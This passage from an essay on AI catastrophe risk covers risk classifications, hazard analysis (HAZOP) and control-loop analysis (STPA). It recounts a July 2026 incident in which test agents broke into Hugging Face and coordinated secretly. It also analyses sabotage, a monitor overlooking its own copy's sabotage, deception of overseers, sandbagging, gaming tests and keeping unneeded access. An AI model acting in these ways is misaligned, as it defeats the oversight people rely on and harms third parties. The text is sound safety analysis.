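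The origin classes depend on what people know and want. When a small group causes harm, the class is "unseen" if the group did not foresee the harm, "accident" if it foresaw the harm but did not intend it, and "malicious" if the harm was deliberate. When millions of people are involved, the matching classes are "latent" (nobody has noticed the damage), "commons" (people know about it but cannot coordinate to stop) and "conflict".

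These classes separate cases that Avin's grid merges, such as different kinds of nuclear war, which share one entry. For Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, a nuclear war that begins with a false alarm and ends in nuclear winter is an accident that grows by leverage and destroys humanity's habitat. A conventional war that escalates, wrecks civilisation and leaves the survivors unable to cope with a later disaster is a conflict that removes a capability. Better warning systems would help with the false alarm but do little about the escalating war.

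They also classified an AI agent that unexpectedly improves itself and then kills people to stop them from interfering. Its origin is unseen, it grows by leverage, and its endgame is agency, meaning that something deliberately tries to reach everyone. They called the origin unseen because they knew of no machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. A class that depends on what people know needs updating as they learn. A developer that now tests its models for dangerous behaviour can hardly claim that the possibility never occurred to it, so "accident" would fit better today.

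### Multiplying the chances

The three layers lead to a simple formula. For a given risk over a given period, the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global if it occurs, and e is the probability that it causes extinction if it becomes global. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, because in this scheme every extinction passes through the two earlier stages, and it doesn't assume that the layers are independent.

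Suppose c is 10%, g is 20% and e is 5%, so p = 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any factor halves the total risk, to one in two thousand. Cutting c by five percentage points also halves the risk, but cutting g by five points reduces it by only a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times for their money. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100% and very hard to reduce, so the money should go to prevention and resilience. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, diminishing returns favour spreading a large budget across all three.

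Halving one factor halves the total only if the other two stay fixed, and they often won't. Suppose the 10% chance of a catastrophe consists of an 8% chance of a mild one, which becomes global one time in ten, and a 2% chance of a severe one, which becomes global six times in ten. Together these give the same g of 20%. A new prevention programme then cuts the chance of a mild catastrophe from 8% to 3% but doesn't affect the severe kind. This halves c to 5%, but severe cases now make up more of the remaining catastrophes, so g rises to 30%. As a result, p falls by only a quarter, to 0.00075. Tests that catch an AI system's clumsy failures and miss its subtle ones would have the same effect.

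Measures at one layer can also change another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues left such interactions out of their model, but they mention travel restrictions that slow a pandemic but also slow the search for a treatment. Layers can fail together because they rely on the same people and equipment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* about the institutions that would both prevent an AI catastrophe and organise the recovery. An agent that works against several safeguards at once could raise all three factors.

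Some existential catastrophes don't pass through these stages. Of the existential catastrophes in Bostrom's classes, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cover only extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki give permanent disempowerment its own sequence, in which AI systems take over consequential decisions, people gradually lose influence, and the realistic ways of regaining it disappear. They also reject any universal formula that multiplies factors such as an AI's capability, autonomy and access, because a person can do great harm with a system that has little autonomy.

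### Weakness at home

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (a 2024 chapter, first published as an article in 2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas argue that the field pays too much attention to spectacular events. They write existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure, using all three terms as disaster researchers do. The formula is a reminder that a weak society can fall to a small shock. Unlike p = c × g × e, it can't be calculated, because nobody has units for the three terms.

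They sort vulnerabilities by how people came to have them:

- Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for food and air.
- Passive ones come from omission. Nobody has built an asteroid defence.
- Active ones come from negligence, for example the worldwide reliance on a few uniform crops that a single disease could destroy.
- Intentional ones are there on purpose. An intelligence service may know of a flaw in critical software and keep it secret for its own use.

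Omission, negligence and intention are familiar legal ideas, and Liu and colleagues want to show where law could help. Law can't do much about people's need for air, but it can oblige an agency to report a software flaw. Their treatment of AI is less convincing, because they list misaligned AI as an intended vulnerability, though misalignment is by definition unintended. Negligence would usually be the better label.

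Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* that much of the danger comes from inside the "global system", their term for the worldwide web of economic, political and cultural relations. Nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI come from people responding to incentives, unlike an asteroid, which comes from outside. In their view, companies race to build more powerful AI largely because of economic and geopolitical pressures, despite many concerns about the consequences. Competition rewards what works for a firm or a state, which may not be good for the world as a whole.

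The same system can amplify harm. In 2021 one container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each ladder less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Greater interconnection has the same effect on the world economy, and a loss of diversity and a growing dependence on technology make it more vulnerable. Arnscheidt and colleagues also describe latent risk, which lies dormant until conditions change. For example, if countries cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere and then suddenly stopped, the planet would warm very fast.

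They acknowledge that a focus on systems can hide the responsibility of particular actors. Only a handful of companies lead AI development, and a regulator can summon their managers.

### The two AI cases on Avin's dimensions

| Dimension | July 2026 incident | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system | Sociotechnological: two companies' computer systems, far below the global threshold | Sociotechnological: the economy, the state and culture |
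| Spread | The internet, and a message board on which agents passed on files and ideas | Competition between firms and between states; culture that AI systems produce and people share |
| Failed prevention | All four levels, from a single decision not to stop a run to poor contact between companies | Mainly beyond institutional: those who hold back alone fall behind |

We learn much more about the July incident from this scheme than from the outcome classes, even though the incident was not a global catastrophe. The last row has the most detail, with failures at four levels. The advice on June 27 to let a run continue was an individual failure. The leaders of the July 4 response apparently never learned what one team at OpenAI had seen in May, which was a failure between colleagues. The decision to resume cyber evaluations was an institutional failure. The two companies were also slow to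 connect their investigations, which was a failure beyond any one institution.

The other rows help readers judge how much worse the break-in could have been. If the agents had altered the models and datasets that Hugging Face offers to the public, every organisation that downloaded them could have spread the damage further. A safety team can protect that route without predicting which agent will attack or why.

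Gradual disempowerment fits this scheme less well, although its spread and the failure to coordinate are easy to describe. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, it is a commons risk if people see what is happening and a latent risk if they don't. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues' paper as an example of amplification, in which AI's effects on society and the economy grow into a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) likewise includes the erosion of economic and political structures among the threats that can accumulate.

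The first row is the problem, because a critical system is one whose disturbance threatens humanity's ability to survive in its current form, and the economy in this scenario may be producing more than ever. An analyst could reply that "current form" includes people having a say in their own affairs. That reading is reasonable, but it brings back the value judgements that a scheme based on causes seemed to avoid.

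### Hazard, spreader, critical system or safeguard?

AI can fill any of these roles. It is the hazard in the weaponised AI scenario, one of eight in Avin's grid. An agent that copies itself from server to server would be a spread mechanism, specifically a digital replicator. AI becomes part of a critical system once farms or hospitals can't run without it, and Arnscheidt and colleagues expect its use in agriculture to deepen people's dependence on technology. AI also serves as a safeguard, as when Hugging Face detected the July intrusion with monitoring that uses AI.

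The same application can play different roles in different scenarios. In Bostrom's example, surveillance prevents one catastrophe but supports a tyranny. Liu and colleagues describe AI surveillance that might catch someone engineering a pandemic but could also reveal nuclear weapons that a country relied on keeping hidden, which might make war more likely. Similarly, Barrett and colleagues note that in engineering, an AI system can be the controller, the thing being controlled, or both.

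"AI" is therefore a poor name for a category in this kind of scheme. An analyst should classify what each AI system does in a scenario and expect the same system to appear more than once. When it does, the dimensions can no longer be assessed separately. Suppose an agent attempts sabotage in one task out of 100, and an AI monitor misses one attempt in ten. If the two fail independently, one task in 1,000 contains undetected sabotage. But suppose the monitor is a copy of the same model, and whatever leads the agent to sabotage a task also leads the monitor to overlook it nine times out of ten. Then nine tasks in 1,000 contain undetected sabotage, even if the monitor missed only one attempt in ten when engineers tested it on other models' sabotage.

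Overlapping roles also make a dangerous system harder to switch off. OpenAI could stop all use of its research model in July because no customer relied on it. If the model had been running hospitals and detecting intrusions, shutting it down would have removed a critical system and a safeguard along with the hazard.

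## Generating failure categories from deviation guidewords

The empty cells in Avin and colleagues' grid can prompt researchers to imagine catastrophes that nobody has studied. Chemical engineers have used a similar technique on a much smaller scale since the 1960s. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes each part of a design in turn and combines its purpose with a fixed list of short prompts, called guidewords, to find ways that part could go wrong. The method began at Imperial Chemical Industries, a British company, where three people spent three days a week for four months in 1963 studying the design of a new phenol plant. They first looked for alternatives to each part of the design, then switched to looking for deviations from the intended design.

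### How a study works

A HAZOP needs a design that is fairly complete and unlikely to change much. The team usually includes an independent leader, a recorder, a designer, and people who will operate and maintain the plant. They divide the design into nodes, which are sections small enough to have a clear purpose, such as a tank or a length of pipe. For each node they state the design intent, which is what should happen there in normal operation.

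Suppose one node is a pipe that carries coolant, a mixture of water and antifreeze, to a reactor where a chemical reaction gives off heat. The intent is for 200 litres of coolant a minute to reach the reactor from nine o'clock, before the operator adds the last ingredient. The team chooses the parameters that matter, such as flow, temperature, composition and timing, and combines each one with every guideword. For example, "no" combined with "flow" gives "no coolant flows". The team skips combinations that mean nothing, such as "reverse temperature".

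The guidewords below follow a list that Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, adapted from the international standard for HAZOP.

| Guideword | Meaning | In the coolant pipe |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intent happens, and nothing else happens instead | No coolant flows |
| More | A quantity is too high | Too much coolant flows |
| Less | A quantity is too low | Too little coolant flows |
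| As well as | The intent happens, along with something extra | Air enters the pipe with the coolant |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | Water arrives without the antifreeze |
| Reverse | The opposite of the intent happens | Coolant flows back from the reactor |
| Other than | Something quite different happens | Steam from a cleaning job enters the pipe |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | Coolant starts at eight |
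| Late | Too late by the clock | Coolant starts at ten |
| Before | Too soon in the sequence | Coolant starts before the operator has filled the reactor |
| After | Too late in the sequence | Coolant starts after the last ingredient goes in |

For each deviation that makes sense, the team records the possible causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards. For example, coolant might stop flowing because a pump failed or because someone closed the wrong valve. The reactor would overheat and might burst. If the only safeguard is an alarm that runs on the same power supply as the pump, the team would probably recommend giving the alarm its own supply. The team then moves on to the next guideword. Reviewing a medium-sized plant, with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, takes about 40 meetings.

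The case for spending so much time is that a small fixed vocabulary makes experts consider deviations they would not have listed unprompted. An engineer asked what could go wrong with a coolant pipe will soon think of a leak or a broken pump, but she may not think of coolant flowing backwards until the leader reads out "reverse". Working through the list also makes the team examine the dull parts of a plant as thoroughly as the interesting ones, and it leaves a record. Someone who reads it ten years later can see that the team considered reverse flow and why they thought it harmless.

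Guidewords can't supply knowledge that the team lacks. Guiochet warns that the results depend heavily on who takes part, and that they become doubtful if the team makes the study's scope too broad or uses too many or too few guidewords. There is also no systematic way to adapt guidewords to a new field, so the quality of the new set depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them.

### A walking robot

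Robots have no flow or pressure to combine with the guidewords, so Guiochet took the parameters from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), which software engineers use to describe what a system does. The diagrams list the conditions that must hold before, during and after each task, the messages between a person and the robot, and the robot's changes of mode.

One of his cases is a robotic walking frame that helps elderly patients stand, walk and sit down. Before it helps a patient stand, its battery must have enough charge to finish and to help the patient sit down again. Applying "no" to this condition describes a failure in which the robot starts to lift the patient with too little charge and stops partway, so the patient may fall. The recommendation was to calculate the robot's maximum power consumption beforehand and use the lowest estimate of the remaining charge. Applying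 "other than" describes a failure in which the robot has enough charge but registers too little, so it does not start, which confuses the patient but hurts nobody.

Guiochet reports figures for the walking frame and for two factory robots that work near people. The totals below combine his counts for conditions and messages.

| Robot | Combinations considered | Deviations with a meaning | Deviations with a recommendation | Hazards |
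|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot arm (PHRIENDS project) | 1,694 | 768 | 394 | 21 |
| Walking frame (MIRAS project) | 993 | 297 | 157 | 16 |
| Factory parts carrier (SAPHARI project) | 2,520 | 152 | 86 | 28 |

Each study took one analyst less than half a month, so the number of combinations was manageable. Many deviations led to the same hazard. For the walking frame, a fall caused by the robot came up 51 times in the analysis of conditions and another 37 in the analysis of messages. The number of deviations is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a study was, and the parts carrier had the fewest meaningful deviations but the most hazards. A different person analysed each robot, and the share of combinations found meaningful ranged from 6% to 45%, possibly because the three analysts had different ideas of what was worth writing down.

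Some evidence suggests that the method finds hazards people would otherwise miss. A preliminary workshop on the walking frame found six hazards, and the guideword study found those six and ten more, including the risk that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The guidewords may not account for all of the improvement, because Guiochet attributes much of it to having drawn every scenario in advance. The evidence also isn't independent, since his laboratory developed the method.

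### Adapting the method to machine learning

With machine learning, engineers have to look for the causes of a failure in the data and the training as well as in the finished machine. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies HAZOP separately at three levels: the whole system, the model's development, and the model's internal layers. Its example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an image-recognition model to find its dock. At the system level, "no action" means the vehicle drifts off course because no camera data has arrived. At the development level, "wrong label" means the model makes inaccurate predictions because someone labelled the training images incorrectly.

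The adapted list keeps some of the old guidewords with new meanings, so that "less" refers to too little data instead of too little water. It also adds five: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". Some of these are less useful than the words it keeps. "Wrong", for example, doesn't identify a particular kind of failure, as "reverse" does. "Perturbed" is more interesting because it covers an adversary outside the project who tampers with the data.

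The eleven nodes in Qi and colleagues' example do not include the objective that the model learns to satisfy. This omission hardly matters for a model that recognises a dock, because the labels define the right answer. For an agent that pursues goals over many steps, the objective would be the most important node in the study. Qi and colleagues present their example as an illustration and do not test whether analysts find more hazards with the new guidewords than with the old ones.

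An extended form of HAZOP can also be the first step of a longer analysis. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines one with fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes. The paper uses both to set numerical safety requirements for a vehicle's machine-learning components.

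Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) faced a different difficulty in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. They were studying Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote computer code, and nobody understood well how such a model might fail, so they began by measuring what it could do. Codex handled two or three related variables but struggled with four or more, and a single word in a request often determined whether its code was correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which describes the research versions of Codex, had already listed code that does not match the user's intent as one of the model's safety problems.

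Those limits are years out of date, but measuring capabilities first still makes sense. A team that asks what would happen if an agent did "more" than its developers allowed needs to know how much more it could do. The answer is very different for a model that can't write a working exploit than for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The most recent adaptation is in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). It uses the guidewords "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if" as part of a test of whether the person who decides to deploy an AI system understands it, rather than to describe ways the system can misbehave.

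The test is set in an imaginary company that wants an AI agent to write software for the robots it makes. The decision-maker has 90 minutes, without help from AI, to apply the six guidewords to the system description and find weaknesses that nobody has recorded. To pass, they must find at least two that an expert judges new and credible. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest applying guidewords to each claim, piece of evidence and assumption in the argument that the system is safe. For example, "assumed" might lead someone to ask whether anyone had checked how carefully employees review the agent's code when they are busy. Nobody has run the test yet, so its value is unknown.

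### Crossing the guidewords with goal, scope and effort

None of these adaptations applies the guidewords directly to what a misaligned agent might do. The table below does, but it is an illustration, not a published taxonomy. Its three parameters are the goal an agent pursues, the scope of its actions, and the effort it makes. The intent is that the agent pursues the goal its developers had in mind, acts only where they allow it to, and works as hard as the task warrants.

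"Known" marks a type of failure that AI safety researchers already discuss. "Unnamed" marks a deviation that makes sense but has no common name. "Empty" marks a combination that has no clear meaning or repeats another cell.

| Guideword | Goal pursued | Scope of action | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Unnamed: acts without pursuing any goal | Known: refuses a legitimate task | Unnamed: gives up at once |
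| More | Empty | Known: goes beyond what its developers allow | Known: persists when it should stop |
| Less | Empty | Unnamed: uses fewer tools than the task needs | Known: underperforms, perhaps deliberately |
| As well as | Known: pursues an added goal | Known: finishes the task and causes side effects | Empty |
| Part of | Known: pursues a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal | Unnamed: works on only some of the systems it should | Unnamed: takes care only where someone will check |
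| Reverse | Known: sabotages the task | Known: manipulates the people who oversee it | Empty |
| Other than | Known: pursues a different goal | Known: acts on the wrong system | Empty |

Eleven of the 21 cells match known types, five are unnamed and five are empty. That is a good result for seven guidewords and three parameters, but it should not count as a successful prediction. "Reverse", for example, yields manipulation only if the analyst takes it to mean that the agent directs its overseers. Guiochet reads "reverse" similarly when he applies it to messages, as a swap of sender and receiver. Even so, an analyst who had never heard of AI manipulating people might well have left the cell empty.

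The unnamed cells are a better test because no one could have filled them in hindsight with familiar names. One describes an agent that takes care only where someone will check, which is a plausible danger that a developer could look for by comparing the quality of checked and unchecked work. Another describes an agent that uses too few tools, which is mostly a nuisance.

The July 2026 incident falls into several cells. The agents exceeded their permitted scope, acted on the wrong system, apparently pursued a proxy (passing the test) and persisted when they should have stopped. The combination made them dangerous, but a HAZOP record has one row for each deviation, so a team isn't required to consider two together. Systems theorists make a related, broader criticism that accidents often come from interactions between parts.

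Some known types of failure don't appear in any cell:

- An agent may behave well in tests and badly once it is in use. During the tests, every parameter would match the intent. Analysts could fill this gap by adding a parameter such as "behaviour when nobody is watching".
- A user may want something harmful. An agent that helps is then doing what the user intended.
- Harm may build up from many decisions that all go to plan. In gradual disempowerment, a firm that replaces its accountants with AI gets exactly what it wanted.
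- Developers may specify the wrong goal, and the agent may pursue it faithfully.

A new parameter takes care of the first gap fairly easily. The last one raises doubts about whether HAZOP suits misalignment at all.

### When nobody has stated the intent

Qi and colleagues explain that HAZOP users assume problems arise only from deviations from the design intent. Misalignment often starts with an intent that someone stated wrongly or never stated. Suppose developers reward a coding agent for passing tests, and it learns to write code that passes them without working properly. If an analyst takes "pass the tests" as the design intent, there is no deviation to record. The table above has a cell for this failure only because the design intent used there was the goal the developers had in mind, which they may never have written down.

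Carlucci and colleagues decided against using HAZOP to study loss of control partly for this reason. They judged that it suits processes with well-defined nodes and a clear design intent, but not systems in which something may be working against the people in charge. Khlaaf and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can evaluate code written by a model without a specification to compare it with, and that requests in ordinary language are often ambiguous.

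Even a careful developer can't state every intent in advance, because users supply many of them later. *ARGOS* (2026), which proposes a new way to derive safety requirements for robots, criticises hazard analyses that start from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" and "lift". A robot that follows spoken instructions has no such list. An analyst might find that lifting a pan is safe and never consider a user who tells the robot to carry hot oil past a small child. *ARGOS* claims that the older methods fundamentally fail. I'd treat that claim with some scepticism because the paper is offering an alternative to them, but the problem it describes is real.

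The same difficulty appeared on a small scale in Guiochet's study of the robot arm. The guideword "less than", meaning that a message is sent less often than intended, produced no deviations. The diagrams didn't specify how often to send messages, so the analyst had no intended frequency to compare against.

A defender of HAZOP can reply that the specification can also be a node. Its intent is to express what the developers want, and the guidewords apply to it as they would to a pipe. For the July tests, "part of" helps the team notice that a retrieved flag shows the agent obtained the data but not how. "No" prompts them to look for what the instructions omit, such as what the agent should do if a task has no solution. These questions are easy to write in hindsight, but asking them doesn't require foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face.

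Engineers already do something like this. Guiochet's record for the walking frame lists a specification error among the possible causes of the battery problem. Qi and colleagues treat labelling as a node, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues apply their guidewords to claims and assumptions. Khlaaf and colleagues distinguish high-level requirements, which express a system's purpose, from the lower-level requirements that designers derive from them. A HAZOP team could check each level against the one above.

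The highest level has nothing above it. This rarely matters in a chemical plant, since everyone agrees that the reactor should not burst. But the developers of a general-purpose AI model would have to say what it should do for millions of people who want different things, including some things the developers would rather it refused. Guidewords can show that a specification is incomplete, but they can't determine what it should contain. There is also no end to the things a helpful agent should not do, and "no" helps only with omissions that somebody on the team can think of.

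The reply is much stronger for limits that apply to every task. HAZOP-UML already includes these as invariants. One of Guiochet's examples is that a robot should not move faster than 20 centimetres a second. For an AI agent, similar limits might be that it never contacts anything outside its sandbox and that it stops when someone tells it to. A team can state these limits and look for deviations from them without describing the agent's goal or knowing what the user will ask for. This makes the scope column of the table more useful in practice than the goal column, even though misalignment concerns goals.

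OpenAI had at least one such limit in July, because it intended each agent to work alone. Applying the guideword "no" to that limit gives the deviation of agents working together. The next columns of the record are for causes, consequences and safeguards. To fill them in, a team would have had to write down how anyone would notice the communication that the leaders of the July 4 response missed.

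## Classifying unsafe control actions

A HAZOP team looks for deviations in each part of a design, but an accident can happen even when every part works. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators had replaced the catalyst pellets, which speed up the reaction, and were warming the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene as they restarted the plant. The ethylbenzene reacted with the pellets and gave off gas. A protection system then closed the outlet to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves.

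Nancy Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), points out that none of the plant's physical controls failed before the reactor gave way. The operators and designers all believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this in tests, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The operators also thought the reactor was starting too slowly. They had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, so they added heat.

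Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that older methods of safety engineering treat accidents as the result of failed parts, or of deviations that make parts fail. Software doesn't fit that assumption, because it doesn't wear out. It usually contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. Operators also now spend much of their time supervising automation, and they make mistakes when they misunderstand the system's state. She therefore treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines have to keep a system within certain limits, such as a maximum pressure, and a loss occurs when they don't.

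Leveson doesn't reject the older methods, and calls HAZOP "very powerful". *An STPA Primer* (2013), also by Leveson, goes further, claiming in its opening chapter that STPA finds all the causes that other techniques find, and more. That is a strong claim from the method's inventor, and the Moerdijk case doesn't prove it. STPA could have made the plant's analysts write down their belief that the new catalyst wasn't reactive and ask how anyone would notice if that stopped being true, but it could not have revealed that the catalyst was reactive.

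### From losses to unsafe commands

STPA describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller gives commands, called control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. The controller may be a person, a computer or a management team. It has a process model, which is its picture of the process's state, and a control algorithm, which is how it decides what to do.

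NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows how a control loop can fail without a broken part. Thomas (2025) explains in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* that the spacecraft's legs unfolded as planned during the descent, and the vibration briefly triggered the touchdown sensors. The computer registered a landing and switched off the engines, as its specification required. The lander fell to the surface at 50 miles an hour. The computer's process model was wrong, although the sensors and the computer both worked as designed.

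An STPA study has four steps:

1. Analysts agree on the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, commands, feedback and controlled processes.
3. They go through each command and work out when it would be unsafe.
4. They look for scenarios that explain why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect.

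The method's categories come from its third step. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. It sorts these actions into four types, which it illustrates with an aircraft's automatic brakes.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command leads to a hazard | The system doesn't brake after landing |
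| Giving the command leads to a hazard | The system brakes during a normal takeoff |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The system brakes too long after touchdown |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The system releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed down enough to taxi |

Whether braking is safe depends on the context, so every entry has to state the context. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* gives the example of an operator who opens a train's doors while the train is moving. Analysts can negate each entry to get a requirement, in this case that the operator must not open the doors while the train is moving.

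Two of the handbook's rules are especially useful for AI. Analysts must list an unsafe command even if a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard won't work. A developer who has a monitor watching an agent must therefore still list "the agent deletes customer records." The handbook also distinguishes control from obedience. Air traffic controllers control pilots, but a pilot may disobey them to keep the flight safe. A diagram can show an engineer controlling an AI agent without assuming that the agent will obey.

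### Why the four types are complete, and what they omit

The handbook calls the four types "provably complete". We can follow the reasoning by thinking of a command as a switch that is either on or off at any moment. Safety may require the switch to be on, require it to be off, or not depend on it. The only possible mistakes are therefore that the switch is off when it should be on, or on when it should be off.

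Timing errors are combinations of these two. Suppose an aircraft needs its brakes on from 2 to 20 seconds after touchdown. If they come on at 6 seconds, they are too late, because they were off for four seconds when they should have been on. If they come on at 2 seconds and go off at 15, they stop five seconds too soon. Analysts can also account for the strength of braking by treating "brake gently" and "brake hard" as separate commands. Every unsafe command therefore belongs to at least one type. Some belong to two, since a command that comes too late was also missing for a while, but this overlap does no harm in a method for finding hazards.

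The argument depends on knowing when the switch should be on. HAZOP analysts work this out from the design intent, which causes problems when developers have stated the wrong intent. STPA analysts work it out from the hazards, which is an advantage over HAZOP's guidewords for misaligned AI. For example, a coding agent might submit code that passes its tests but doesn't work. If STPA analysts have listed faulty software as a hazard, they can record the submission as an unsafe control action even if the developers asked only for passing tests.

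However, the proof covers only the commands on the list. For an aircraft brake, engineers can get the list from the design, and according to the handbook, they would never include a command that was always unsafe. Nobody designs an AI agent's actions one at a time. Developers give the agent general tools, such as the ability to run commands on a computer, so a single arrow on the diagram covers everything from listing files to breaking into another company's computers.

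A control diagram can also leave out controllers. OpenAI meant each agent in its July tests to work alone, so a diagram of the intended design would have had no arrows between agents. A team could have checked every arrow for all four types of unsafe control action and never considered the agents' message board.

According to the handbook, analysts can start with an incomplete diagram and revise it as the analysis reveals gaps, and an unsafe command that matches no listed hazard is a sign that a hazard may be missing. But analysts can add a missing arrow only once somebody has thought of it. The four types don't prompt that thought, whereas applying the guideword "no" to the rule that agents work alone does, which is a good reason to use both methods. Barrett and colleagues, who apply STPA to AI, say that to their knowledge no hazard analysis technique can guarantee finding every hazard.

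### One control loop, worked twice

Suppose an engineer supervises an AI agent that manages a company's databases. The engineer can pause the agent, and the agent can give other programs access to customer records, so the agent is the controlled process in the first control loop and the controller in the second. The table below applies the four types of unsafe control action to both commands, as an illustration rather than a published analysis.

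| Type | The engineer pauses the agent | The agent gives a program access to customer records | Possible misalignment in the agent's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent is deleting the wrong files and the engineer lets it continue | The refund program needs access and the agent withholds it | Refusal or deliberate underperformance |
| Given | The engineer pauses the agent halfway through moving records, which leaves them incomplete | The agent gives access to a program that doesn't need it | Going beyond the task |
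| Wrong time or order | The engineer pauses the agent after it has deleted the files | The agent gives access before the engineer has approved it | Acting without permission |
| Wrong duration | The engineer ends the pause before anyone has found the fault | The agent leaves access open after the job is finished | Keeping powers it no longer needs |

The categories in the last column appear only when the agent is the controller. In the engineer's loop, misalignment can explain why a pause is necessary, but any unsafe command comes from the engineer. A company that analysed only that loop would have a thorough list of supervision mistakes but would miss what the agent might do. Entries in the agent's column don't prove misalignment, because an agent could make any of these errors by accident.

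Deception is in neither column because a false report from the agent to the engineer is feedback, not a command. Analysts don't consider it until the fourth step, when they ask why the engineer failed to pause the agent. Manipulation is harder to place. Barrett and colleagues mention "control inversion", in which an AI comes to control the people who are supposed to control it. To examine that in the third step, an analyst would have to draw another loop with the agent as the controller and the engineer as the process.

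The human side of OpenAI's response to the July incident fits three of the four types. In hindsight, staff failed to give a stop command on June 27, ended the interruption to cyber evaluations too soon on July 7, and stopped the evaluations too late for Hugging Face after the alert of July 19. Each failure needs a different remedy: clearer rules on when to stop a run, stricter conditions for restarting, and faster detection.

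### When a person is the controller

Barrett and colleagues studied only loops in which a person controls a system that contains AI, and only during operation. They left out AI controllers, interactions among several agents, and the managers and regulators above the human controller. For each component of the loop, they asked how an advanced AI could contribute to a loss of control there.

| Part of the loop | One of the causes they describe |
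|---|---|
| The person's control algorithm | Staff know they should take the AI offline but depend on it too much to do so |
| The person's process model | Staff think the AI is less capable than it is |
| The controlled process | The AI pursues goals of its own and complies only when commands don't interfere with them |
| The channels for commands and feedback | Transmission errors or delays hold up a command |

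Their full table of causal factors links each scenario to a hazard, a command and the AI characteristics behind it, such as agency or situational awareness. They arrange it so that someone responsible for a particular system can start with a hazard and look for its causes, while someone who writes rules for AI can start with a characteristic and see what it might lead to.

The entry on dependence covers part of gradual disempowerment, because it explains why people might never give a stop command even though they could. But it applies to people who still control the system they depend on. Barrett and colleagues say they have not fully addressed systems with no single controller, and an economy that runs on thousands of firms' AI systems would be one.

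They state that their work and framework "do not attempt to address loss of control concerns such as alignment", although misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour appear several times in their scenarios. They probably mean that they classify some of the consequences of an AI having the wrong goals but offer no way to give it the right ones.

The classification is not consistent, though. In one example table, an AI with unintended goals counts as a failure of the human controller's process model, because the person assumed the AI had different goals. In the main text, almost the same scenario appears under the controlled process. Both descriptions can be true, but they lead to different remedies. If the staff learn what goals the AI has, their process model becomes correct, but the AI still has unintended goals. A safety team that had filed the problem only under the process model could then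 mark it as solved.

Barrett and colleagues also include an AI that ignores a command because obeying would endanger the system. This AI may understand its designers' aims better than the person giving the command. A taxonomy that counted all disobedience as misalignment would misclassify this AI, though staff may find it hard to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

They leave open whether the framework applies to AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities, and note that there can be no evidence on this yet. They point out that STPA already handles some cases in which a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one, such as a chief executive who runs an organisation of thousands, but concede that an AI may differ in its speed and in how far it can scale up deception. They add that modelling a system nobody could control might still be worthwhile, because designers could learn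 from the model that they shouldn't build the system. This assumes that the diagram would reveal the problem, which is doubtful if the designers' process model of the AI is wrong too.

They tested the framework on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to read chat messages and flag possible bomb threats, and found it straightforward to apply. Since they invented both the framework and the case, this shows that the table is usable, but not that using it would reveal the most important dangers.

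### A generic developer and a late stop command

Carlucci and colleagues treat AI as both a controller and something controlled. They modeled a generic AI company using developers' public documents, laws and research on controlling AI, and gave it monitoring, code review and other safeguards that such companies describe. Their control structure has three controllers: a software engineer, a safety and security oversight team, and an AI coding agent. The engineer and the oversight team give commands to the agent, which writes code and runs commands that change the company's codebase.

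They list six losses to the company: intellectual property, adherence to ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over its code and infrastructure. They think harm to everyone else belongs in a separate analysis with society as the stakeholder. This keeps the study manageable, but it means that stolen technology counts as lost property, even though the greater danger could be what the thieves do with it.

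The eight hazards are states in which one or more of those losses could follow:

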